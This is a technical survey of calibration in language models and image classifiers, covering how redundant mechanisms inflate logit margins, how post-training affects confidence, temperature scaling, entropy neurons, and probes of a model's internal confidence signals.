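Within one model, answers with wider margins are usually more likely to be right, but the width of a margin doesn't tell us how likely. Kieback, Amadasun and colleagues (2026), in *TASR*, measured the lead of the top token over the runner-up as language models answered questions from retrieved passages. On one set of questions, Qwen 3.6-27B had an average lead of 6.71 nats when it was right and 3.96 when it was wrong.

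The comparison breaks down between models. Gemma had by far the widest margins and the lowest score.

| Model | Average margin | Score with one passage (F1, out of 100) | Chance of being right, estimated from the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 9.50 | 35.5 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 4.66 | 48.9 | 0.52 |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 3.71 | 52.8 | 0.49 |

For the last column, Kieback and colleagues measured how often each model was right at each margin on 100 practice questions, then used those rates to convert the model's margins into probabilities. After this conversion, Gemma went from the most confident model to the least confident.

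### Counting the same evidence twice

Overlapping mechanisms are one reason a margin can overstate the evidence, as in the earlier example of a copied mechanism. Bayes' rule shows where the error comes from. Suppose there are two equally likely answers, A and B, and a mechanism picks the right one 80% of the time. Its support justifies odds of 4 to 1, or a margin of 1.39. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the signals from two such mechanisms, the log odds for A are

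$$\ln\frac{P(A\mid s_1,s_2)}{P(B\mid s_1,s_2)} = \ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} + \ln\frac{P(s_1\mid A)}{P(s_1\mid B)} + \ln\frac{P(s_2\mid A,s_1)}{P(s_2\mid B,s_1)}.$$

The last term is what the second signal adds once we already know the first. A network that simply adds the two mechanisms' log odds ignores $s_1$ in that term. This is correct only if the signals are independent given the truth, meaning that when one mechanism is wrong, the other is no more likely than usual to be wrong too. (They will still agree often, because both are usually right.)

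If the mechanisms are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time. When they agree, they are right in 64 out of 68 cases, or 94%. Multiplying their odds gives the same result, 16 to 1.

If both mechanisms read the same cue, they always agree and the second signal adds no information, so the last term should be zero. The answers are right 80% of the time, but softmax still gives them a probability of 94%. With five copies, it would give 99.9%.

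Partial overlap falls in between. The last column of the table shows how much to shrink both contributions to get the right probability.

| How often the second mechanism copies the first | Right when they agree | Probability from the plain sum | Correct weight for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 94% | 94% | 1 |
| Half the time | 86% | 94% | 0.65 |
| Always | 80% | 94% | 0.5 |

Naive Bayes classifiers are known for this overconfidence. They multiply the odds from every feature as if the features were independent given the class. A naive Bayes spam filter would count "Hong" and "Kong" as two pieces of evidence, although the two words nearly always appear together. In 2001, Zadrozny and Elkan proposed sorting such a classifier's scores into bins and using the accuracy in each bin as the probability.

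Naive Bayes often picks the right class anyway, because counting evidence twice usually exaggerates a lead without reversing it. But it can reverse the lead. Suppose one cue favours A by 4 to 1 and an independent cue favours B by 9 to 1. The true odds are 9 to 4 for B, but counting the first cue twice gives 16 to 9 for A.

### Training can correct the sum

The main objection to this argument is that training adjusts all of a network's contributions together, so it can shrink the ones that overlap. In the example with two copies, halving each contribution lowers the probability from 94% to 80% and the average loss from 0.615 to 0.500. Gradient descent should find an improvement that simple, so redundancy alone doesn't have to make a network overconfident.

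Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, develop this idea into a theory of language models. A model that is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident could lower its loss by being less confident in those cases. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this type would lower its loss. They then assume that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, makes all the easy adjustments that would. The assumption is plausible, but they have only partial proofs of it.

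They tested the theory by sampling 50 answers to each question and grouping those with the same meaning. They took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. In more than 650 experiments on maths and trivia questions, base models (those with pretraining only) were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly. Even models with under a billion parameters did well.

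Base models were underconfident when they reasoned step by step about maths. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples. According to the theory, calibration can fail here because a model can't adjust its confidence in an answer if it can't yet predict which answers its reasoning is likely to reach.

These results are good evidence that more redundancy does not always mean more overconfidence. But the training data and the loss prevent overconfidence by penalising it, so it can appear when either stops doing so.

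### When almost every training answer is right

Training can calibrate two copies to a probability of 80% only if a fifth of their training answers are wrong. If both are right on every training example, larger contributions always lower the loss, and the training data doesn't show how often they will fail on new inputs. The resulting confidence can also be too low. The networks for addition modulo 13 were right on every pair, with probabilities from 0.42 to 0.994.

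Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, relate calibration to the whole distribution of margins. If $m_i$ is the margin of the correct answer on example $i$, they define

$$Q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-m_i}.$$

They prove that when all $n$ training answers are right and there are $K$ possible answers, the expected calibration error on the training set satisfies

$$\frac{Q}{K} \le \mathrm{ECE} \le (K-1)\,Q.$$

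With ten classes and a margin of 10 on every example, the calibration error is at most 0.0004. An error this small is easy to achieve because accuracy is 100% and confidence is close to it.

The upper bound also holds on new data, but confident mistakes make it useless because an image with a margin of −10 adds about 22,000 to the sum. Wide margins on the training set therefore guarantee good calibration only on that set.

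Morosini and colleagues saw this gap when they trained a small image classifier with Muon, an optimiser that produced unusually wide training margins. Calibration error fell almost to zero on the training images but stayed high on test images. They note that the lead of a model's top answer over the runner-up can keep growing on test images while calibration gets worse, because the model's confidence in its wrong answers is growing.

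They then added two penalties to the loss. One discourages predictions that change when the image is altered slightly, and the other discourages margins that change steeply with the input. On a larger classifier trained with Muon, the penalties reduced the test calibration error from 0.065 to 0.019, and accuracy rose slightly. With three other optimisers, the error fell by 0.003 to 0.025. So margins that stay wide when the input changes slightly seem to be a better sign of reliability than margins that are merely wide. The experiments covered only small image tasks and didn't examine how many mechanisms produced the margins.

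Fine-tuning can have a similar effect on language models. In *Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos* (2026), Akturk, Sahin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on sets of multiple-choice questions. On common-sense questions, the median margin of the correct answer was 22.1, or odds of about four billion to one over the strongest wrong answer. The model got 85% of the questions right, but when it was wrong, it typically gave the right answer a probability of about one in fifty million.

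### When mechanisms start to fail together

The weights a network learns can be right for its training data but wrong for other data. For example, an image classifier might have one mechanism that uses texture and another that uses colour. On photographs, each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, so adding their logits at full strength correctly gives 94% confidence when they agree. Pencil sketches have neither cue, and both mechanisms might respond to the white background instead. If they then always agree and are right 60% of the time, the network's confidence will still be 94%.

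In *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2026) found that ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, had a calibration error of 3.7% on ordinary photographs, 13.8% on corrupted ones and 22.3% on sketches.

We would expect this if mechanisms failed together, but it could also happen if each one simply became less accurate. If the two mechanisms in the example each fell to 60% accuracy and stayed independent, they would be right 69% of the time when they agreed, but the network's confidence would still be 94%. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to measure whether the mechanisms are wrong on the same inputs.

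### When training rewards something else

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further to follow instructions, suit people's preferences or solve problems. This post-training often uses a reward that doesn't depend on whether the model's probabilities are accurate.

Suppose again that the evidence supports A with a probability of 80%, which is therefore also the best output under cross-entropy. Now suppose that the model samples an answer and gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If it gives A a probability $p$, its expected reward is

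$$0.8p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.6p.$$

The expected reward is 0.68 at $p = 0.8$ and rises to 0.8 at $p = 1$, so the model does best by always choosing A. Counting the evidence for A twice moves the model closer to always choosing A, and the reward never penalises the extra confidence.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) observed this tendency when they trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards correct answers. On competition problems, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its overconfidence, measured as the calibration error from bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, was already high at 0.312 before this training and rose to 0.362.

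They also argue that extreme margins are risky on unfamiliar inputs. The logits change continuously with the input, so a model that is almost certain on a training example will also be almost certain on nearby inputs, even those with a different right answer.

Adding a calibration term to the reward can help, but the two existing methods that Ma and colleagues tried also reduced accuracy. They instead had the model write its confidence after its reasoning and rewarded that part separately. Across five maths benchmarks, this lowered calibration error from 0.435 before training to 0.128 and matched the accuracy of ordinary GRPO.

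Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, seems to harm calibration less than reinforcement learning does. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports that GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, improved accuracy more but left models overconfident, while supervised fine-tuning gave much better calibration, even on unfamiliar data. The paper's explanation is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses the model already produces, and none of the sampled responses had a well-calibrated final decision.

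In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) give the clearest comparison of confidence before and after post-training. They tested six pairs of models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and measured confidence by the probabilities the models gave to the answer letters.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
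|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Every model became more accurate and less well calibrated. The average calibration error rose by 15.8 percentage points. Post-training without the chat format accounted for 13.1 of those points, and the format added the rest.

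The type of post-training also matters. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The last was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer, so developers who want high scores have a reason to reward guessing.

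None of these comparisons measured redundancy. Post-training may have made the existing mechanisms overlap more, or it may just have scaled up the logits.

### Dividing every logit by the same number

If the only problem is that all the logits are too large, there is a simple correction. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a 2017 paper by Chuan Guo, Geoff Pleiss and others, drew attention to overconfidence in modern networks and proposed temperature scaling. It divides the logits by a temperature $T$, as Truong did in the grokking experiments, but only after training has finished:

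$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The temperature is chosen to fit labelled examples held out from training. A value above 1 shrinks every margin without changing the top answer. If a network has two exact copies of a mechanism, a temperature of 2 would undo the double counting completely.

The correction can be large. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) needed a temperature of 3.3 for Gemma 3 12B on two-option questions about the latitudes of cities. That temperature reduces a margin of 6 to 1.8, which lowers the probability from 0.9975 to 0.86. A calibration error of 0.09 remained after the correction.

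Akturk and colleagues went a step further by combining Qwen2-7B with a smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B. Their combined logits are

$$z = \alpha\, z_{\text{large}} + \beta\, z_{\text{small}},$$

with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fitted to held-out questions. This is close to a direct test of the argument about fitted weights, although it uses two models instead of two mechanisms inside one. The table shows the results on the common-sense questions.

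| Method | Loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 2.557 | 14.4% |
| Two large models combined as an ensemble | 1.925 | 10.4% |
| Large and small model, equal weights of 0.5 | 1.489 | 12.6% |
| Large model with one temperature | 0.525 | 3.5% |
| Large and small model, fitted weights | 0.473 | 2.8% |

With fitted weights, adding a second source of support narrowed the median margin from 22.1 to 3.8, because both weights were far below 1. The model's confidence fell slightly on right answers and much more on wrong ones. Its average loss rose from 0.003 to 0.121 on questions that the large model had answered correctly, and fell from 17.7 to 2.6 on the others.

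Rescaling with a single temperature achieved about 97% of the reduction in loss. The small model supplied the rest, which no rescaling of the large model could have achieved. Combining the two models gave a lower loss than using a single temperature in all 24 combinations of models and datasets.

The largest gains came from pairing a Llama model with a Qwen model. Models from different families may share fewer mistakes, in which case the second adds more independent evidence. However, the small Qwen model was also bigger than the small Llama model it replaced, which could explain the difference.

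### Why one temperature is not enough

A single temperature can't correct for overlap that varies from input to input. Suppose our two mechanisms use independent cues on half the inputs and the same cue on the other half. Whenever they agree, the margin is 2.77. The table covers 100 inputs of each type, and the best single temperature is 1.55.

| Inputs | Mechanisms agree | Right when they agree | Probability before scaling | Probability after scaling |
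|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent cues | 68 | 94% | 94% | 86% |
| Shared cue | 100 | 80% | 94% | 86% |
| All | 168 | 86% | 94% | 86% |

After scaling, the expected calibration error is zero, because the network is right 86% of the time when its confidence is 86%. But it is underconfident on every input with independent cues and overconfident on every input with a shared cue. These errors can also occur when training fits the weights, so a model that is well calibrated overall may still count evidence twice on particular inputs.

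Sometimes the margin itself shows how much correction an input needs. Suppose only one mechanism responds to some inputs, giving a margin of 1.39, while two copies of it respond to others, giving a margin of 2.77. The answers are right 80% of the time in both cases. A temperature of 2 corrects the probability at the wide margins but lowers it from 80% to 67% at the narrow ones. Using a temperature of 1 for the narrow margins and 2 for the wide ones gives the correct probability in both cases.

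The recalibration method of Guo, Tao and colleagues, called SMART, learns this kind of rule. A network with only 49 parameters takes an input's margin (the top logit minus the runner-up) and outputs a temperature. With two possible answers, the margin $m$ and the desired probability $p$ determine the temperature exactly:

$$T = \frac{m}{\ln\bigl(p/(1-p)\bigr)}.$$

With more answers, the margin only limits the range of suitable temperatures. The table compares calibration errors for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a transformer-based image classifier.

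| Model and images | No correction | One temperature | Temperature based on margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, photographs | 3.65% | 2.17% | 0.52% |
| ViT-B/16, photographs | 5.62% | 3.60% | 0.48% |
| ResNet-50, sketches | 22.32% | 2.06% | 0.92% |
| ViT-B/16, sketches | 16.57% | 5.75% | 0.98% |

A single temperature removed most of ResNet-50's error on sketches, so most of that error came from the overall scale of the logits. On photographs, a large share of both models' errors depended on the margin. Guo and colleagues also tried basing the temperature on other quantities. For ViT-B/16, the remaining error was 0.75% when the temperature depended on the model's confidence and 0.97% when it depended on all the logits.

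They found that, among ViT-B/16's answers with similar confidence, those with wider margins tended to be more underconfident, so wide margins don't always mean overconfidence. With a thousand classes, answers with the same confidence can have very different margins. An answer with a probability of 50% has a margin of 0.2 if the runner-up has 40%, but 3.9 if the runner-up has 1% and the rest is spread over many other classes.

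A rule based on the margin can correct double counting only if overlap and margin vary together. It would not help with the mixture of independent and shared cues in the earlier table, because both types of input have a margin of 2.77 when the mechanisms agree. With only two possible answers, the margin determines the output probabilities, so no method that uses only the output could tell those inputs apart. Distinguishing them would require information from inside the network about which mechanisms responded and whether they were using the same cue.

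## Which components change confidence without changing the answer?

Some neurons in the last layer of a language model raise or lower its confidence while leaving the ranking of possible next words almost unchanged. Researchers call them entropy neurons, after the usual measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability, and highest when every answer is equally likely. An entropy neuron has much the same effect as temperature scaling, except that its activation can change from one word to the next.

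### How an entropy neuron works

The unembedding matrix, which converts the final vector into logits, maps a few directions in the residual stream to almost zero. An entropy neuron writes a large vector in one of these directions. This has almost no direct effect on any logit, but it makes the final vector longer. Normalisation then divides by a larger number, so all the logits shrink together.

Suppose the final vector has a length of 6, and the unembedding would give three tokens scores of 60, 42 and 24 without normalisation. Dividing by the length gives logits of 10, 7 and 4. An entropy neuron then adds a vector of length 8, at right angles to the final vector, in a direction that doesn't affect the scores before normalisation. The length grows to $\sqrt{6^2+8^2} = 10$.

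| Length of the neuron's output | Length of the final vector | Logits | Margin | Probability of the top token | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10, 7, 4 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| 4.5 | 7.5 | 8, 5.6, 3.2 | 2.4 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 10 | 6, 4.2, 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.84 | 0.51 |

At full strength, the neuron narrows the margin from 3 to 1.8, as a temperature of 1.67 would, and the ranking stays the same.

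In real models, the unembedding doesn't completely cancel these directions, and in some models, such as GPT-2, normalisation also adds a fixed bias that doesn't shrink with the rest of its output. Either effect could reorder two tokens with nearly equal logits.

### How researchers found them

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) coined the term "entropy neurons" in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They were looking for neurons with large weights, because weight decay penalizes such weights and training should keep them only if they are useful. In a version of GPT-2 Medium, the neuron with the 15th-largest weights had the most uniform effect on the logits of any neuron in the model. Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities, so the neuron seemed to have no purpose.

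Forcing the neuron's activation to higher values raised the normalisation scale and the entropy, but the rank of the true next token mostly stayed the same. Another neuron writes in nearly the opposite direction and lowers entropy. In the example, such a neuron could cancel part of the first neuron's output, cutting that output's length from 8 to 4.5 and widening the margin from 1.8 to 2.4.

Forcing a neuron's activation doesn't show how the model uses that neuron on ordinary text, and Gurnee and colleagues noticed cases where a higher activation lowered entropy.

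*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains the mechanism in more detail. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, and the unembedding maps about a dozen of them to nearly zero. Six entropy neurons in the last layer write almost entirely into those dimensions.

Researchers then set each neuron to its average activation, first letting the normalisation scale respond and then holding it fixed. For 100 random neurons, the loss changed by about the same amount both times. For the entropy neurons, it changed much less when the scale was fixed, so much of their effect passes through normalisation. That share was about 80% in GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in the Pythia and Gemma models, where much of the effect comes from changing the logits directly.

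Training with dropout seems to enlarge the space that the unembedding ignores. Stolfo and colleagues compared versions of Pythia-160M trained with and without dropout, and found that the dropout version's unembedding responded more weakly to about ten directions. They attribute this to dropout encouraging redundant encoding, which leaves some directions unused. If so, this kind of redundancy gives the neurons that control confidence more directions to use.

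The effect also appears when models answer questions. *INTRYGUE* (2026) reports that ablating 30 entropy neurons consistently lowered the entropy of answers on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short passages. Ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer changed almost nothing.

### Do they really leave the answer alone?

In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models prompts that contradicted what the models had learned, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". They then set 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5 to their average activations.

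Of the answers that had come from the model's own knowledge, 99.5% still did, but the answer to the Kentucky prompt changed from "English" to "Japanese". The change was clearest among answers that had matched neither the model's knowledge nor the prompt. Of these, 2.5% switched to the prompt's false answer, compared with 0.3% when the researchers ablated random neurons. The corresponding figure for Llama 3 8B was 6.2%.

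Rescaling can't reverse the order of two logits, so these switches must come from the neurons' small direct effects or the fixed bias, both described above. The results also weaken part of the original description, because the entropy neurons in Llama 3 8B had smaller weights than most other neurons in their layer.

### Token-frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that adjust confidence by writing directly to the logits. When a model has little information about the next token, a sensible fallback is to predict tokens according to how common each one is. In Pythia-410M, whose training text is public, they found that the output was closer to these token frequencies when entropy was high.

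If $f_i$ is token $i$'s share of the training text, a token-frequency neuron changes the logits roughly by

$$\Delta z_i = \lambda\left(\ln f_i - \overline{\ln f}\right),$$

where the bar marks the average over the vocabulary. A positive $\lambda$ favours common tokens, and a negative one favours rare tokens.

Suppose one token is 100 times as common as another and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The common token gains 0.46 on the rare one. A lead of 2 for the rare token shrinks to 1.54, while a lead of 2 for the common token grows to 2.46. A token-frequency neuron can therefore widen some margins and narrow others, and it can reverse a narrow lead.

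One of the neurons Stolfo and colleagues found, number 417 in the last layer, brings the output closer to the general token frequencies by suppressing common tokens. They explain that this happens because the model tends to predict common tokens even more often than their frequency warrants. The neuron makes the model less confident, which raises its loss on predictions it gets right.

### Removing layer normalisation

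If entropy neurons work through normalisation, they should stop working without it. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested this on the GPT-2 models. At each normalisation step, they replaced division by the vector's size with division by a fixed number. They changed one step at a time, fine-tuning the model as they went so that it could adapt.

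In the original GPT-2 Medium, ablating the three strongest entropy neurons lowered entropy by just over 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%. After the replacement, the same three neurons still had large weights and wrote into the ignored directions, but ablating them had no measurable effect.

The modified model was also overconfident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its expected calibration error rose from 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first error as 0.0019, but gives a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020.)

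Entropy neurons can explain only part of this. Entropy fell by about 12%, almost four times the effect of ablating the three neurons. Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three entropy neurons in an ordinarily fine-tuned GPT-2 small. Its entropy then matched that of the model without normalisation, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06. The researchers suggest that other components may have worked less well on inputs whose size now varied more.

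In GPT-2 XL, the largest model, calibration error rose only from 0.022 to 0.025, and ablating the top three entropy neurons moved confidence in the opposite direction from the smaller models.

### Base and post-trained models

Post-training often makes models overconfident, but Du, Li and colleagues (2025) conclude in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence. They checked whether post-training weakens these neurons in Llama and Mistral models. In each version of a model, they took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weights and picked the ten with the most uniform effect on the logits. Base and post-trained versions had mostly the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights.

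The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that post-training doesn't replace these neurons or substantially change what they write. The comparison didn't measure how strongly they respond. In the example above, the same neuron leaves a margin of 2.4 or 1.8 depending on its activation, so post-training could raise confidence just by making the neuron less active. Ablating the neurons in both versions of the model and comparing the changes in entropy would test this.

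### A hedge against confident errors

Stolfo and colleagues suggest that entropy neurons act as a hedge. If other mechanisms make the margin too wide, narrowing it raises the loss slightly when the answer is right and lowers it a lot when the answer is wrong.

Suppose a model chooses between two answers and is right 99% of the time, but has a margin of 10. Its average loss is 0.100, nearly all of it from the 1% of mistakes. Narrowing the margin to 4.6, which corresponds to a probability of 99%, lowers the average loss to 0.056. The loss on a right answer rises from 0.00005 to 0.01, while the loss on a wrong one falls from 10 to 4.6.

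Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 small changes the model's confidence without changing its answer. When Stolfo and colleagues stopped the neuron's activation from rising above its average, the loss fell slightly where the model had been right and rose where it had been confidently wrong. In one example, the neuron limited the loss when the model wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes". The strongest entropy neuron in Llama 2 7B showed the same pattern.

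Shrinking the logits lowers the loss on confident mistakes but raises it on confident right answers. A neuron that shrinks them is therefore useful only if it is most active where the model would otherwise be too confident. Ablating any of the three neurons in GPT-2 Medium raised the average loss, which is modest evidence that they are most active in those cases.

Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. They can make a model very confident when text repeats, although repeated text doesn't always continue the same way. After "Mr. Smith", for example, the next "Mr." may introduce someone else.

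Stolfo and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on 100-token passages, each repeated once. Capping neuron 2378's activation during the repetition at its average from before the repetition cut the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70%. For phrases that repeat naturally in web text, the reduction was up to 20%. The neuron was therefore lowering the model's confidence in a prediction that other components had produced.

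They also tested what activates the neuron. Switching off the most important induction head cut the neuron's activation during repetition from about 9 to 4. Replacing the head's output with its average over repeated text left the activation at about 8. That average contains little information about which token comes next, so the neuron seems to respond mainly to a general sign that text is repeating rather than to the margin of a particular answer.

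Some entropy neurons don't fit the hypothesis. Limiting two of them in GPT-2 small during repetition slightly raised entropy, so those two were making the model more confident.

Components other than entropy neurons also adjust confidence. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons promoting groups of related tokens become more common in the second half of a model, but that many neurons near the end suppress such groups. Neurons that suppress years, for instance, are active far more often when the next token is a year. Such neurons may lower the model's confidence in a plausible guess, but they can also change the answer. *Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, 2025) found that models answering multiple-choice questions adjust their confidence in the upper layers after they have settled on an answer.

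None of these experiments tested whether the hedge responds to redundancy. An entropy neuron could correct for double counting by becoming more active when several mechanisms rely on the same cue. This would fit Nakkiran and colleagues' theory that training makes any easy adjustment to confidence that lowers the loss. But a neuron that responds to repeated text may correct only for the fact that copying sometimes fails, and respond the same way whether one head or ten support the copied word.

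To test whether entropy neurons correct for overlap among the mechanisms behind an answer, researchers could compare inputs on which the top answer has the same lead before normalisation but the mechanisms overlap to different degrees. If the neurons do correct for overlap, they should be more active where it is greater. Researchers could also strengthen one margin-building head and measure whether the entropy neurons respond.

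### What this means for measuring margins

Adding up contributions before normalisation misses entropy neurons. In the example, the top token leads by 18 before normalisation in every row of the table, while the actual margin ranges from 1.8 to 3. Dividing each contribution by the final vector's length gives the right total but still assigns the entropy neuron a contribution of zero, even though removing it from the last row would widen the margin by 1.2.

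The same problem affects other components. Baroni and colleagues compared direct logit attribution for each attention head in GPT-2 small with the change in the correct token's logit when they subtracted the head's output and recomputed the normalisation. On average, the two differed by 49% of the true effect's size. In the version of the model without normalisation, they matched exactly. These figures are for single logits, so the error for a margin could differ. Removing normalisation did not make gradient estimates of patching effects more accurate, so those errors must have other sources.

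Ablation captures changes in the vector's length, but they are easy to misread. Setting the example neuron to zero widens the margin from 1.8 to 3. If its average output has a length of 4.5, setting it to that average widens the margin only to 2.4. Neither change alters the evidence for any token, though the wider margin can make it look as if the neuron had been providing evidence against the top answer.

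Researchers can separate the two effects by running each ablation twice, as Stolfo and colleagues did, once with the normalisation scale free to change and once with it held fixed. Comparing more than one pair of answers also helps, because pure rescaling changes every gap between logits by the same proportion, while a component that supports a particular answer changes some gaps more than others. Holding the scale fixed gives a better measure of how much a component favours one answer over another, but only the run with a free scale measures its full effect on the model's confidence.

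## Can confidence be read from activations better than from the output?

Small classifiers trained on a model's activations often estimate the chance that the model is right better than its stated confidence does, and sometimes better than its output probabilities do. The advantage shrinks if researchers first recalibrate the output, and it can disappear on unfamiliar questions. Researchers don't seem to have tested whether these classifiers can distinguish several independent mechanisms from several copies of one mechanism.

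### First-order and second-order confidence

A first-order signal is the strength of the evidence that produced the answer, such as the margin or the output probability. A second-order signal comes from a separate evaluation of the answer. Both terms come from research on how people and animals make decisions.

If a model always outputs its highest-scoring answer, the first-order signal favours that answer by definition, however weakly. A second-order signal can favour a different answer, much as someone who can't recall a name may still recognise that a suggested name is wrong.

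Redundancy directly inflates the first-order signal. In the earlier example, two copies of the same mechanism give an output probability of 94%, although the answers are right only 80% of the time. A separate evaluation doesn't have to add the two copies' contributions. If training has fitted it to how often such answers are right, it can return 80% whether there is one copy or two.

A second-order signal, meaning the model's internal evaluation of its own answer, is not guaranteed to be a better measure of confidence than the output. If the evaluation takes the margin as its input, it inherits the inflation caused by redundant mechanisms. It can also share the mistake behind the answer. If a strong association between Sydney and Australia leads a model to name Sydney as the capital, the same association may lead it to evaluate that answer as correct. A second-order signal helps only to the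 extent that its errors differ from those of the answer.

### How a model arrives at a stated confidence

The most detailed evidence for a second-order signal comes from *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* by Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026). They tested Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer Google model, mainly on trivia questions but also on maths problems and MMLU. They repeated the main experiments with Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing before it answers.

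Each prompt contained a question, Gemma's earlier answer and a line break, followed by instructions to rate the answer with one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Gemma might compute its confidence only when asked for the rating, at the final colon of the prompt, or it might do so earlier, as it finishes processing the answer. Attention can't reach later tokens, so activations at the line break can't depend on the instructions. If changing those activations changes the rating, they already contained information about confidence.

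The first experiment used steering, which adds a chosen vector to the activations. To get the vector, Kumaran and colleagues subtracted the average activations for 25 low-confidence answers from those for 25 high-confidence ones. All 50 answers were correct, so the difference could not simply reflect correctness. Adding the vector at the line break raised Gemma's ratings, and subtracting it lowered them, with the strongest effect at layers 21–25. Steering at the final colon had its strongest effect at layers 30–35, and steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

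The patching experiment replaced the embeddings of the answer's tokens with averages, which made Gemma give the lowest rating. Restoring the original activation at the line break in layer 25 alone recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the activation at the next token recovered none. The ablation experiment left the answer intact and replaced the activation at the line break with its average over confident and unconfident answers. This only partly disrupted the ratings.

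The activation at the line break might have been storing the answer itself, which would also affect the rating. Researchers tested this by replacing it with the activation from a different question. Activations from low-confidence answers lowered the ratings of high-confidence ones, and the reverse swap raised the ratings of low-confidence ones. Swaps between answers with similar confidence had less effect, so the activation carries information about confidence, whether or not it also stores the answer.

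Finally, they blocked attention between chosen tokens, using a short prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9.

| Blocked connection | Share of ratings that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Final colon reading the question and answer | about 10%, the same as a control | none |
| Final colon reading the line break | about 21% | 30–36 |
| Line break reading the answer | about 20% | 22–28 |

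Together, the experiments suggest that Gemma gathers information about confidence from the answer, stores it at the line break and retrieves it when asked for a rating. With the longer prompt, blocking the colon from reading the line break had no effect, apparently because the information could take other routes through the more than 100 tokens between them.

### What the stored signal adds

Gemma's rating appears to be more than a readout of its token probabilities. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, including the average and the lowest, together explained only 10% of the variance in the ratings. The activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Interventions at the token just before the answer, whose activations produce the answer's first token, had no effect on the ratings.

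This is good evidence that the stated confidence is more than a first-order readout. But the 38% refers to variance in Gemma's stated confidence, not in whether its answers are right. The average token log probability predicted correctness slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71 for the stated confidence.

The experiments also don't show that the evaluation draws on independent evidence. Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge that second-order signals can be biased, and that a model may become more confident in an answer just by choosing it.

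Redundancy would explain the partial effects. Patching restored one token in one layer while the damage spread through all the others, and the researchers say several overlapping mechanisms may contribute to the rating. They suggest ablation had a limited effect because the signal is spread over several layers or because other pathways compensate. In Magistral, restoring the line break brought back much of the confidence but ablating it did nothing, which is the pattern of an OR gate. Probes could read the confidence from many tokens in Magistral's written reasoning, especially near the end, so the final colon could still get it from those tokens.

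### Noticing an error

Gemma missed most of its own mistakes when asked to evaluate its answers separately. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, showed the model its answers to 7,227 trivia questions and asked whether each was correct. About 76% of them were. Gemma approved 98% of the right answers but also 68% of the wrong ones. An approved answer was therefore right about 82% of the time, only slightly more often than the answers overall, while a rejected one was usually wrong.

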